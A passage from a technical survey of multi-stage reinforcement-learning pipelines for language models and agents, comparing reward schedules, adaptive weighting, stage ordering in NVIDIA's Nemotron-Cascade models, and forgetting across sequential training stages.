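The gradual schedule beat the abrupt one for every model, by 3.2 to 6.9 points. Qian and colleagues conclude that sudden changes in reward scale may harm training. But the gradual schedule beat fixed rewards by only one point on average, and did slightly worse than them for the smallest model. The evidence that the abrupt schedule did badly is therefore stronger than the evidence that gradual change helps.

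It is also unclear whether the suddenness caused the problem. The run with equal maximums used the same rewards as the first 30 steps of the abrupt schedule and never switched, yet it shows about three-quarters of the abrupt schedule's loss. The two changing schedules also ended with different weights. Adding a constant to the reward or rescaling all of it doesn't affect GRPO, so only the ratio in the last column of the schedule table matters. That ratio ended at 12 for the abrupt schedule and 3 for the gradual one. (The description of the gradual schedule suggests that the format reward returned to its original range, which would make the final ratio 6.) A clean test would use the same starting and final weights for both schedules.

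The smallest model's loss was also quite specific. Its accuracy at recognising when none of the available tools was suitable fell from 56% with fixed rewards to 11% with the abrupt schedule and 16% with equal maximums. It could evidently still write tool calls, since it scored 78.0% on basic calls with both the fixed and the abrupt schedules.

Each score apparently comes from a single training run, and repeating the experiment can give quite different results. When Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with the original fixed rewards, it averaged 50.6% on BFCL's "live" tasks, which come from real users, compared with 60.7% in the original experiment. A one-point gain is therefore very weak evidence that the gradual schedule helps.

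Changing a poor reward gradually doesn't fix it either. Qian and colleagues tried adding a reward for longer reasoning, first with a fixed target of 512 tokens and then with a target that gradually doubled. The smallest model scored 46.2% without a length reward, 33.2% with the fixed target and 28.5% with the rising one. The other two models also did worse with the rising target than with the fixed one.

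*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), a robotics paper, offers another argument for changing rewards gradually. It suggests that a sudden switch can cause large shifts in an agent's estimates of future reward and destabilise its policy. This applies to algorithms such as PPO that train a separate network to estimate future reward. GRPO has no such network, so any harm from a sudden switch must arise in some other way.

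### Weights that respond to training

A fixed schedule depends on guessing which skill the model will learn first. Qian and colleagues saw the format reward rise sharply within the first 30 steps. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained on the same data and saw the correctness reward level off first, after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward stayed near zero until correctness had mostly stopped improving. A switch at step 30 would have cut the format reward just as the model was starting to learn from it.

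Their method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), recalculates the weights at every update. For each reward $k$, it divides the standard deviation across the batch, $\sigma_k$, by the mean, $\mu_k$. This ratio is called the coefficient of variation. Each reward's weight $\omega_k$ is its share of the total:

$$\mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}.$$

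A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. SAW first shifts any reward that can be negative so that its values are positive. With GRPO, it weights the rewards before adding them, and with GDPO, it weights the separately standardised advantages.

He and colleagues argue that once the model has mastered a skill, the remaining variation in the reward for that skill is mostly noise. In one of their examples, fluctuations of 0.03 in a nearly perfect reward cancel out a real improvement of about the same size in another reward. This could matter for PilotRL, where a judge model might give slightly different adherence scores to equally compliant attempts. A program that checks format is less likely to produce such noise.

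For a reward that is either 0 or 1, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that earn a 1. For an agent that followed its plan in 95% of attempts and succeeded in 40%, SAW would give adherence 16% of the weight. If adherence slipped to 80%, its weight would rise to 29%. SAW can therefore restore the weight of a skill that starts to deteriorate, which a permanent switch can't do.

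However, the same rule would not put guidance first. An untrained agent that followed its plan half the time and succeeded in 3% of attempts would start with only 15% of the weight on adherence. Adherence would still determine the advantages in every group where all the attempts failed, because the size of its weight makes no difference there.

The baselines were GRPO and GDPO, each tested with equal weights and with weights adjusted using gradients. The gradient method calculates the update each reward would produce by itself, then gives more weight to rewards whose updates agree with the overall direction. The table shows accuracy on a newer version of BFCL.

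| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| GRPO, equal weights | 32.6% | 36.3% |
| GRPO, gradient-based weights | 33.4% | 35.6% |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.5% | 36.4% |
| GDPO, equal weights | 33.8% | 35.6% |
| GDPO, gradient-based weights | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.0% | 36.6% |

SAW improved on equal weights in all four comparisons, but by only 0.1 to 1.0 points. The researchers averaged four evaluations, which reduces noise in testing but doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. SAW's savings in computation over the gradient method are much clearer, since SAW added less than 3% to the time per training step and the gradient method added 159% to 189%. The format reward also rose sooner with SAW than with equal weights.

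He and colleagues didn't compare SAW with ToolRL's gradual schedule or with an abrupt switch. Their results support adjusting weights during training, but don't show that adjusting them based on the model's progress works better than a well-chosen schedule.

### Withdrawing guidance in long tasks

More relevant evidence about long tasks comes from Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, who trained agents on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments. They combined GRPO with on-policy distillation from teacher models that were smaller than the students but had already trained on the tasks. The weight of their guidance was

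$$\lambda = \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{student's recent score}}{\text{teacher's score}},\ 0\right).$$

If the teacher scored 60%, the weight would be 0.75 when the student scored 15% and 0.25 when it scored 45%. Once the student caught up, the guidance stopped permanently. The table shows average success rates after 150 updates.

| Student and teacher | No teacher | Constant guidance | Preset fading | Fading tied to progress |
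|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student, 1.5B teacher | 53.0% | 39.1% | 49.7% | 64.8% |
| 14B student, 1.5B teacher | 61.9% | 40.9% | 47.7% | 66.3% |
| 7B student, 3B teacher | 53.0% | 51.2% | 61.2% | 64.7% |

Students with constant guidance finished with scores close to their teachers' averages of 40.9% and 50.8%. Fading the guidance on a preset schedule helped with the better teacher, but with the weaker one it did worse than having no teacher. As in Behboudian and colleagues' work on good and bad advice, the right time to withdraw guidance seems to depend on its quality, so a gradual schedule isn't enough by itself.

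Keeping an adherence reward might do less harm than keeping distillation. Distillation keeps pulling the agent towards the teacher's choice of words even when every attempt succeeds, whereas an adherence reward cancels out when every attempt complies. The results therefore don't show when PilotRL should drop its adherence reward, or whether it needs to.

ToolRL and SAW are even less informative about that choice, because both kept the format and correctness rewards until the end of training. Correct format also rarely conflicts with a correct tool call, whereas following a bad plan can prevent success. No model in either set of schedule and weighting experiments scored above 5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, so the overall scores are almost no evidence of how models perform on long tasks. None of these experiments compares ending an adherence reward abruptly with ending it gradually while an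 agent learns to complete a long task.

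## Nemotron-Cascade: where to put instruction-following in a long pipeline

A developer who wants one model to chat, solve mathematics problems and repair software must choose the order of many training stages, each of which can damage what the model learned earlier. NVIDIA published two such pipelines, in December 2025 and March 2026, that place instruction-following at different points. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains models on human preferences first and instruction-following second. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts instruction-following first.

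### Five stages, then seven

Both pipelines begin with supervised fine-tuning and then use GRPO for reinforcement learning. Each stage has its own reward and prompts, so the switches between stages are abrupt.

| Place after fine-tuning | Nemotron-Cascade | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human preferences | Instruction-following |
| 2 | Instruction-following | Science questions, tool calls and structured output |
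| 3 | Mathematics | Distillation from earlier versions of the model |
| 4 | Competitive programming | Human preferences |
| 5 | Software engineering | Long documents |
| 6 | | Competitive programming |
| 7 | | Software engineering |

In a preference stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model scores each response by how much people are likely to prefer it.

The first pipeline trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and its reinforcement learning never required them to act over several turns. Even in its software stage, the model received the relevant files and had to write a patch in a single response. The second pipeline trained a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. In its last stage, the model searched a code repository, edited files and ran tests for up to 200 turns, and the reward depended on whether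 the final patch worked.

One reason to train in separate stages is that some tasks take much longer to check than others. A program can check a word limit almost instantly, but in the second pipeline, testing a batch of 2,048 competition programs took about seven minutes on 384 processor cores. If one batch mixed both kinds of task, the quick ones would have to wait for the slow ones. Separate stages would avoid that wait even if their order had no effect on what the model learned.

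### Training a model to obey a word limit

The instruction-following stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as keeping the response under 200 words. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses, and the program checks whether each one complies.

Yang and colleagues use dynamic filtering, which drops prompts whose 16 responses all pass or all fail, because these give GRPO no learning signal. Filtering matters more as the model improves. A model that satisfies a constraint 99% of the time will pass all 16 attempts about 85% of the time, so without filtering, most of a batch of such prompts would be wasted.

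After long training on constraints, the model also used far more tokens than the constraints required. Nemotron-Cascade addresses this with an overlong penalty, which gives zero reward to any response that reaches the limit of about 49,000 tokens before it is finished. The stage lasted about 180 steps, with 128 prompts per step and roughly 370,000 responses in total.

This teaches a much narrower skill than following a plan in an environment. A word limit applies to one response and stays the same while the model writes it, but to follow a plan for heating an egg, an agent has to work out which step it has reached, turn that step into a valid command, and notice when the plan no longer fits the kitchen. In a later experiment on one of NVIDIA's open models, reported in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), the model was allowed one turn per task when training on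 constraints, 200 on tool use, and 250 on software engineering.

### When people prefer the response that breaks the rules

Wang and colleagues measured instruction-following after every stage of the first pipeline. IFEval tests the kinds of constraint used in training. IFBench is harder because its 58 kinds of constraint don't appear in the training data. The "thinking" models always reason before answering, whereas the "unified" model can also answer immediately, as it did on IFEval.

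| After training on | IFEval, 8B thinking | IFEval, 8B unified | IFEval, 14B thinking | IFBench, 8B thinking | IFBench, 8B unified | IFBench, 14B thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 66.3 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 23.2 | 21.2 | 24.3 |
| Human preferences | 45.5 | 50.1 | 56.2 | 23.9 | 24.5 | 25.6 |
| Instructions | 83.3 | 90.4 | 81.3 | 42.1 | 40.5 | 40.4 |
| Mathematics | 84.7 | 92.1 | 84.3 | 39.8 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
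| Competitive programming | 83.1 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 41.8 | 38.1 | 41.0 |
| Software engineering | 83.7 | 90.2 | 81.9 | 41.4 | 40.8 | 41.7 |

Preference training lowered the IFEval scores by 14 to 21 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to preference prompts that resembled those in IFEval and a reward model that gave higher scores for qualities that can conflict with strict constraints. For instance, it might score a full explanation above one that keeps to a word limit.

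The conflict also runs the other way. A program that checks only the word count gives full reward to a terrible summary, as long as it is short enough. In early experiments, training on this reward alone lowered the models' scores on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a judge model estimates which responses people would prefer. For the thinking models, Wang and colleagues therefore combined the two rewards:

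$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) & \text{if the response meets the constraints} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the preference score, standardised within the group of responses to the same prompt. A compliant response of average quality gets a reward of 1.5, and one that is a standard deviation better gets 1.73. A response that breaks the word limit gets zero, however high its preference score. The thinking models gained 16 to 18 points on ArenaHard in the preference stage, then lost 3 to 4 in the instruction stage with this reward. So although the pipeline was built on separate stages, the researchers used a joint reward where two skills conflicted most.

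### Which early stage helped the later ones?

PilotRL argues that learning to follow guidance first prepares an agent to complete tasks. In the first NVIDIA pipeline, preference training prepared the models much more than instruction training did. Preference training raised scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, by 9 to 11 points, even though Wang and colleagues had removed mathematics and competitive programming from its prompts. They attribute the gain to shorter, less repetitive reasoning, which let the models finish more answers within the length limit.

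Instruction training, by contrast, changed scores on LiveCodeBench and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by less than 1.5 points in either direction. When the researchers skipped it and went straight from preference training to mathematics, they got "very similar results" in mathematics. They put it before mathematics mainly because it made the models' reasoning shorter and less varied, which the later stages could reverse. There is no sign that instruction training made mathematics or programming easier to learn.

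### Why the skill lasted in the first pipeline

After the instruction stage, the models went through three more stages with no reward for obeying constraints. Their final IFEval scores were within 0.6 points of their scores right after the instruction stage, and their final IFBench scores were within 1.3. The pipeline had no distillation stage to restore the skill and no penalty to keep the models close to their earlier versions. This is fairly good evidence that instruction-following can last without further reward, at least when the later tasks are mathematics and code.

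Wang and colleagues offer four arguments for why reinforcement learning should cause little forgetting:

- The model trains on its own responses, so it keeps producing old behaviour that is still useful. In supervised training, old examples disappear unless developers put them back.
- The reward favours good results and doesn't require an exact sequence of words, so an update has less reason to overwrite habits that don't affect the result.
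- The rewards in different stages overlap. Less repetition and fewer invented facts, for example, help almost everywhere.
- The prompts in different stages have little in common, and the order runs from general skills to specialised ones, so general training can't overwrite the specialised skills.

The first argument doesn't explain the results for instruction-following very well. Competition mathematics problems don't come with word limits, so the model doesn't practise obeying them while it trains on mathematics. The difference between the prompts seems a better explanation, because updates that improve proofs and programs may hardly affect how the model responds to a word limit.

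Those conditions did not hold in the preference stage, and IFEval scores fell sharply. That stage also used reinforcement learning on the model's own responses, but its prompts resembled the test prompts and its reward conflicted with the constraints. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this exception, and it applies directly to agents. A plan-following stage and a task-completion stage may use the same tasks, and their rewards conflict whenever the plan is bad. PilotRL is therefore closer to the case in which the researchers expect forgetting than to the switch from word limits to mathematics.

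### Why the second pipeline changed the order

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for moving instruction-following to the front. The first is that instruction training can lower preference scores, which later preference training can repair, whereas they found that preference training had a negligible effect on instruction scores. This order also let them drop the preference model from the instruction stage and reward only whether responses met the constraints.

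That seems to contradict the first paper, which reports "much worse results" when the two stages were reversed, though it gives no figures. But preference training changed considerably between the two papers, dropping from about 800 steps to about 25. The second pipeline also penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, which it did in no other reinforcement-learning stage. It also used a larger preference model that reasons about two responses before scoring them. Wang and colleagues had suggested a model of this kind to fix the drop in IFEval scores. A shorter stage with this penalty and a better preference model should do less harm, so both papers could be right about their own models.

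The asymmetry is also less general than it appears. Elsewhere in the second paper, Yang and colleagues write that preference training can partly trade off against instruction-following. Training on preferences both with and without reasoning reduced instruction-following so much that they couldn't fully recover it. They avoided this by doing the preference training only with reasoning.

The choice of benchmark may also hide some damage. The main results for Nemotron-Cascade 2 include IFBench but not IFEval. In the first pipeline, preference training cut IFEval scores by up to 21 points while IFBench scores rose slightly. Those IFBench scores were already so low that they had little room to fall, so a model that scores above 80% may not show the same pattern. Still, a stable IFBench score doesn't rule out losses on more familiar constraints.

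The second reason is that an early instruction stage produces a specialist that can later serve as a teacher in the distillation stage. This is a reason to train a specialist, but not necessarily to train it first. The researchers trained the preference teacher in a separate branch, directly from the fine-tuned model, and could presumably have trained an instruction teacher the same way.

Yang and colleagues think the best order depends on how a given model behaves and learns, so they don't claim that theirs suits every model. Better fine-tuning data had changed their own model enough to require a new order. Their rule of thumb is to limit interference between skills while giving priority to the most important ones. Two developers with the same model but different priorities could therefore reasonably choose different orders.

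### From 83.13% to 82.9%

Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 83.13% on IFBench after its first stage and 82.9% after all seven. The test has 294 prompts, so the difference is less than one prompt.

But the skill didn't have to survive unaided. Three of the later stages gave it some support:

- The second stage included structured output, which made up about 15% of its data and is itself a kind of instruction-following.
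- The distillation stage reused prompts from the instruction stage, and one of its teachers was a version of the model that had completed the first two stages.
- The preference stage penalised changes from the model's previous behaviour.

The model may have lost more than the difference between the two figures. Yang and colleagues report that its IFBench score improved during the second stage. If so, the score rose above 83.13% and later fell, but they don't give the intermediate scores that would show by how much or when.

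The five stages between instruction-following and software engineering were also short, lasting about 200 steps in total, only slightly longer than the instruction stage. The first pipeline is better evidence that instruction-following persists, because its mathematics stage alone took several hundred steps and the later stages included no further practice on the constraints. However, its models had much less skill on IFBench to lose.

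### A good instruction-follower but a weaker agent

Nemotron-Cascade 2 should have been a strong agent if learning to obey constraints first prepared a model well for acting in an environment. The table compares it with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, and with Nemotron 3 Nano, which NVIDIA built from the same pretrained model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Nemotron 3 Nano | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
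|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Unfamiliar constraints in one prompt | 71.5 | 82.9 | 70.2 |
| Multi-Challenge | Instructions and memory across a conversation | 38.5 | 45.3 | 60.0 |
| BFCL v4 | Tool calls | 53.8 | 52.9 | 67.3 |
| τ²-bench | Customer service under a company policy | 49.0 | 58.9 | 81.2 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | Tasks in a computer terminal | 8.5 | 21.1 | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 38.8 | 50.2 | 69.2 |

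Nemotron-Cascade 2 beat Qwen by 12.7 points on IFBench but trailed it by 14 to 22 points on everything else in the table. Of those other benchmarks, Multi-Challenge and τ²-bench are the most relevant because they come closest to testing guidance-following. In Multi-Challenge, the model has to keep to instructions from earlier in a conversation. In τ²-bench, it has to apply a written policy while it uses tools and talks to a customer. For the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, Yang and colleagues repeated one instruction three times in the prompt, telling the model to guide the user through the steps and not carry them out itself. Stating the instruction once was evidently not enough, even though the model had scored high on obeying constraints.

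The scores show that a model's ability to follow instructions can differ widely from its ability as an agent. This doesn't mean that training on instruction-following first made the model a worse agent. Qwen began from a different pretrained model, and Yang and colleagues attribute their model's weaknesses to too little agent training and to pretraining that gave it less knowledge.

The comparison with Nemotron 3 Nano looks like a better test of staging. NVIDIA trained that model on all its reinforcement-learning tasks at once, after using separate stages for earlier models (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025). Nemotron-Cascade 2 used largely the same instruction data. It scored 11.4 points higher on IFBench and about 10 to 13 points higher on three of the four agent benchmarks, but slightly lower on the fourth, BFCL. Yang and colleagues take the overall improvement as evidence for their pipeline.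 But Nemotron-Cascade 2 also had different fine-tuning data and a distillation stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training in sequence, let alone that of putting instructions first.

### Trying every order

Five stages can be ordered in 120 ways and seven in 5,040, so no one could test them all at this scale. Wang and colleagues tried a few alternatives, including training on mathematics and programming before preferences and instructions, but they describe each result in only a sentence or two, without scores. Neither paper compares its sequence with training the same model on all the same tasks together.

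With fewer skills, it is feasible to test every order. *When Domains Interact* (2026) tested all six orders of mathematics, science and logic, along with a mixture of the three. The worst order, science then mathematics then logic, hurt performance in all three subjects and left average accuracy at about 56%. Putting mathematics before science consistently worked better than the reverse, including when puzzles replaced logic. Order can therefore matter a great deal, but the experiment didn't include instruction-following.

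The best order can also depend on which tests the developer counts. In *Falcon-H1R* (2026), training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and then code gave the best average on the main mathematics and coding benchmarks, ahead of mixed training. But the code stage lowered the average on a broader set of tests, so the developers left it out of the final model.

NVIDIA trained its main line of models differently in the same period. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a pipeline that first trains most skills together to prevent regressions, then trains software engineering separately because its rollouts are slow, and ends with preference training. One stated purpose of that last stage is to improve instruction-following, which preference training had damaged in the first Nemotron-Cascade. By October 2026, the pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) applied checkable rewards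 and preference rewards in the same stage, which removes the need to order them.

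## Does the first skill last? ACLArena and other tests of forgetting

After seven training stages, Nemotron-Cascade 2 had almost the same IFBench score as after the first, but some of the later stages included more instruction-following training. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on four skills in sequence without returning to any of them, and tested all four after every stage. By the end of the third stage, the model had lost nearly everything it had gained from the first two.

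### Four skills in a row

The researchers started from Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. The model first learned mathematics from competition problems with whole-number answers, then learned to answer factual questions with a search engine. Next, it learned to act as a customer-service agent for an online shop, with up to fifteen tools and a written policy. The last stage rewarded it for meeting constraints that a program can check, as in NVIDIA's instruction stages.

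Every stage used reinforcement learning with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits the size of updates per response instead of per token. The search and customer-service stages began with supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts, because the base model couldn't make tool calls. Without this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on search produced more malformed and cut-off responses.

| After training on | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Search (NQ) | Customer service (τ³-Bench retail) | Instructions (IFEval) | General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) |
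|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.46 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 | 65.1 |
| Mathematics | 25.83 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 | 79.0 |
| Search | 23.33 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 | 79.2 |
| Customer service | 6.04 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 | 67.3 |
| Instructions | 10.21 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 | 79.5 |

Search training lowered the model's mathematics score by only 2.5 points. Customer-service training then lowered its AIME score to slightly below the untrained model's and cut its search score by two-thirds. On multi-step search questions, the model scored 9.4, compared with 11.1 before any training. The instruction stage included no mathematics or searching, yet it raised the NQ score from 14.6 to 33.5 and the AIME score from 6.04 to 10.21.

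Customer service looks like the most durable of the first three skills, but it had to last through only one later stage, and that stage had no supervised step. Instruction-following came last, so the experiment doesn't test whether a trained ability to follow instructions lasts. The model's IFEval score did fall from 46.0 to 39.8, but the ability it lost came from pretraining. Search training doesn't always cause such a loss, since the base model's IFEval score rose to 62.4 when the researchers trained it on search alone.

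### What came back in the last stage

Wang and colleagues also trained a separate model from the same base on instructions alone. Its scores weaken the case that NQ rose from 14.6 to 33.5 because the first model had kept its search skill and began using it again.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Instructions only | All four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, NQ | 13.3 | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| Search, other one-step questions | 22.3 | 45.1 | 44.9 |
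| Search, multi-step questions | 11.1 | 25.3 | 25.0 |
| General knowledge | 65.1 | 80.2 | 79.5 |
| Mathematics | 6.46 | 0.00 | 10.21 |

On the search benchmarks it hadn't trained on, the four-stage model did no better than the instructions-only model, which never had a search stage. Learning to obey constraints probably makes a model better at following any prompt, including one that says to search and then answer. The apparent recovery on those benchmarks may therefore be a side effect of the last stage. On NQ, however, the four-stage model scored 7 points higher than the instructions-only model, so it may have kept some of its search training.

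The evidence that some mathematical ability survived is better. Instruction training by itself reduced the AIME score to zero, but the same training at the end of the sequence raised it. The most likely reason is that customer-service training had suppressed, but not removed, some of the ability the model gained in the mathematics stage.

The general-knowledge score is the clearest case of changed behaviour. It fell by 12 points after customer-service training and recovered fully after a stage on things like word limits. That stage can't have retaught the model facts from 57 subjects, so most of the answers must still have been stored in the model when it failed to give them.

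The search scores hint at something similar. A model trained only on customer service scored 19.6 on multi-step search questions, about twice the 9.4 of the model trained on search first and customer service second. If customer-service training had simply erased the search skill, the two models should have scored about the same. The earlier search training seems to have interfered with the later behaviour. A clash of syntax probably wasn't the cause, since the researchers had converted all the tasks to one tool-call format.

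*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes a comparable failure within a single task. When training collapsed, the agents produced malformed tool calls but kept the underlying competence. A low score can therefore mean that the agent no longer writes valid calls, runs out of time, or searches properly but gets the answer wrong.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates these possibilities for gains from training by counting a gain as new knowledge only if the original model finished all eight attempts at a problem and got every one wrong. One could apply the same standard to losses, and count a search skill as lost only if the agent makes valid searches, finishes its attempts and still always fails. The overall scores in *ACLArena* don't show whether search skills are lost in this sense.

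### Which steps changed the model

Wang and colleagues also compared the models' weights. For each stage $k$, they subtracted the base model's weights from the trained model's:

$$\Delta\theta_k = \theta_k - \theta_0.$$

They then calculated the cosine similarity between these differences, which is 1 if two changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The change after mathematics training had a similarity of only about 0.08 with the change after all four stages. The researchers conclude that later training had turned the overall change almost entirely away from the mathematics direction.

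A simpler explanation is that the mathematics update may still be there in full, alongside much larger later updates. The final change is the sum of them all. If the later updates are at right angles to the mathematics update, a cosine of 0.08 means only that the final change is about twelve times as long as the mathematics update.

When the researchers isolated the reinforcement-learning part of each stage's update, the similarities between stages were all within 0.004 of zero, meaning the updates were nearly at right angles. The researchers take this as evidence that each skill needs its own direction, so one set of weights has to be a compromise. But updates that directly undid one another would have clearly negative similarities.

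The size of the updates is more informative. Supervised fine-tuning typically changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning did. A second, token-level test also points to the supervised steps. The researchers gave each later model AIME solutions that the model had written after its mathematics stage, and checked at every token whether the later model still ranked the same token first.

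At about 95% of positions, the mathematics model had been nearly certain of its choice, and the final model agreed with 99.7% of those choices. The other 5%, where the mathematics model had been less certain, changed much more:

| After | Agreement at uncertain positions |
|---|---|
| Search, supervised step | 73.8% |
| Search, reinforcement learning | 73.8% |
| Customer service, supervised step | 67.2% |
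| Customer service, reinforcement learning | 67.2% |
| Instructions, reinforcement learning | 66.8% |

Nearly all of the change happened in the two supervised steps, so they seem the most likely cause of the collapse in the AIME score. But the supervised step for search changed more of these choices than the one for customer service, and the search stage as a whole did little harm to mathematics. The main results also don't include benchmark scores taken after each supervised step and before the reinforcement learning that followed, so it isn't clear when the collapse happened.

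Overall, the final model agreed with about 98% of the tokens. The solutions averaged more than 11,000 tokens, so it would have made a different choice about 220 times in each, and a few of those could ruin a solution. The test can't show which ones, because it gives the later models the mathematics model's reasoning up to each point, so they never have to continue from their own mistakes. Agreement also kept falling slightly in the last stage while the AIME score rose, so the partial recovery did not come from restoring the old choices.

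Wang and colleagues tested one training order on one base model. Their single-skill models show that order doesn't cause all the conflicts between skills. For example, training on search alone lowered the telecom customer service score from 17.5 to 6.4. But those models can't show how much of each skill would remain under a different order, such as one that starts with customer service.

### Chat first or mathematics first

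Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, tested both orders of training on general chat, where a reward model scored each response, and mathematics, where the reward depended on the final answer. Chat is not the same as following a plan, but the experiment comes close to testing whether to teach a general skill before an outcome-scored one.

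The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B for two epochs on each skill. The chat score averages three benchmarks, one of which ranges from −100 to 100.

| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Both mixed together | 58.9 | 38.0 |

Forgetting was worse when chat training came first. The chat score fell by 6.9 points during the mathematics training that followed, whereas in the reverse order the mathematics score fell by only 1.3 points. Yet the model trained on chat first finished slightly ahead on both skills. The model trained on mathematics first reached only 38.3 in chat, almost 10 points less than with chat training alone.

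Cai and colleagues call this second problem rigidity and connect it with entropy, which measures how varied a model's choices are. Mathematics training usually lowered entropy and chat training raised it. A model that begins chat training with low entropy tries fewer kinds of response, so it has less to learn from. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend training first on the skill that keeps entropy high. The measurements fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't vary entropy separately from the order of training.

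The recommendation worked much less well for Llama-3.1-8B. When it was trained in the order the Qwen results favored, its chat score fell from 29.2 after chat training to −0.1 after mathematics training. In the other order, it finished with 31.0 in chat but lost about 4 points in mathematics.

The length of the second stage also matters. After four epochs of chat, the Qwen model scored 50.7. Two epochs of mathematics lowered that to 47.2, while four lowered it to 40.3, a drop about three times as large. PilotRL's final stage ran for only one epoch, which may be one reason its adherence curve stayed level.

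After a third stage, on instruction-following, the Qwen model's mathematics score depended heavily on the order of the first two. It scored 59.9 when trained on chat, mathematics and then instructions, but 0.9 when the first two stages were swapped. In the swapped order, its average on general knowledge and logic was 35.3, higher than before the third stage. The mathematics tests include school word problems, so it seems more likely that the model stopped giving answers in a form the grader accepted than that it forgot basic arithmetic while keeping its other abilities.

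Some preliminary runs support this suspicion. The mathematics score fell drastically during chat training when the mathematics stage had rewarded only correct answers. It kept rising when the reward had also required the reasoning and the response to appear between the right tags in the right order. A firmly established format may protect a skill. However, the runs without the strict format rule also used an extra reward for varied output, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

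Mixing all three skills in training avoided the collapse. The mixed model scored 59.3 in mathematics and 49.3 in chat, while the better sequence scored 59.9 and 31.5. The sequence did better on instructions, at 39.2 to 33.2. However, the gradients for chat and mathematics often conflicted during mixed training, and the paper's main proposal is a way to remove those conflicts.

### Twenty pairs of environments

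Experiments on agents are more encouraging. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in one environment and then in another. They used five environments: ALFWorld, WebShop, BabyAI, the crafting game TextCraft and SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine. That allowed 20 ordered pairs.

| First environment | Score after its own stage | Average after a second environment | Largest fall |
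|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 86.5 | 85.9 | 1.4, after SearchQA |
| SearchQA | 46.1 | 45.2 | 3.2, after ALFWorld |
| TextCraft | 80.9 | 75.0 | 9.3, after SearchQA |
| ALFWorld | 92.0 | 88.8 | 6.4, after BabyAI |
| BabyAI | 88.8 | 89.5 | 0.2, after TextCraft |

The first score fell in 15 of the 20 pairs, but by only 2 points on average. *ACLArena*'s search score fell by more than 30 points in a single stage. When Xi and colleagues trained an agent in all five environments one after another, it performed about as well as an agent trained on all five together, though forgetting was more noticeable in ALFWorld and SearchQA. They tried only a few of the possible orders.

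They also write that the second skill matched or exceeded what the model could learn from that environment alone. Their detailed results don't quite support that, because the second score was lower in 15 of the 20 pairs and 2.3 points lower on average across all 20. The largest drop came from training on ALFWorld and then BabyAI, which gave a BabyAI score of 75.6 instead of 88.8. So in these experiments, training in sequence lowered scores on the second skill about as much as on the first.

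The agent more easily lost abilities it had never trained. Training in BabyAI lowered the base model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the researchers think the agent came to rely on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide. But an agent that had already trained in WebShop scored 86.4 there after BabyAI training, almost the same as before. Training in an environment seems to protect the agent's skill there from later training elsewhere.

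All five environments reward the agent for completing tasks, and the agent always uses the ReAct format, so the second stage keeps rewarding some of the same habits. That makes the set-up easier than one that rewards the agent for obeying a plan only in the first stage.

### Robots that remembered

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) found even less forgetting in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on one simulated task after another, with no measures to preserve earlier skills. On one set of tasks, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.3 percentage points. In three other task orders, the average change ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 0.3. Forgetting was also low over a sequence of 30 tasks.

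They trained with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

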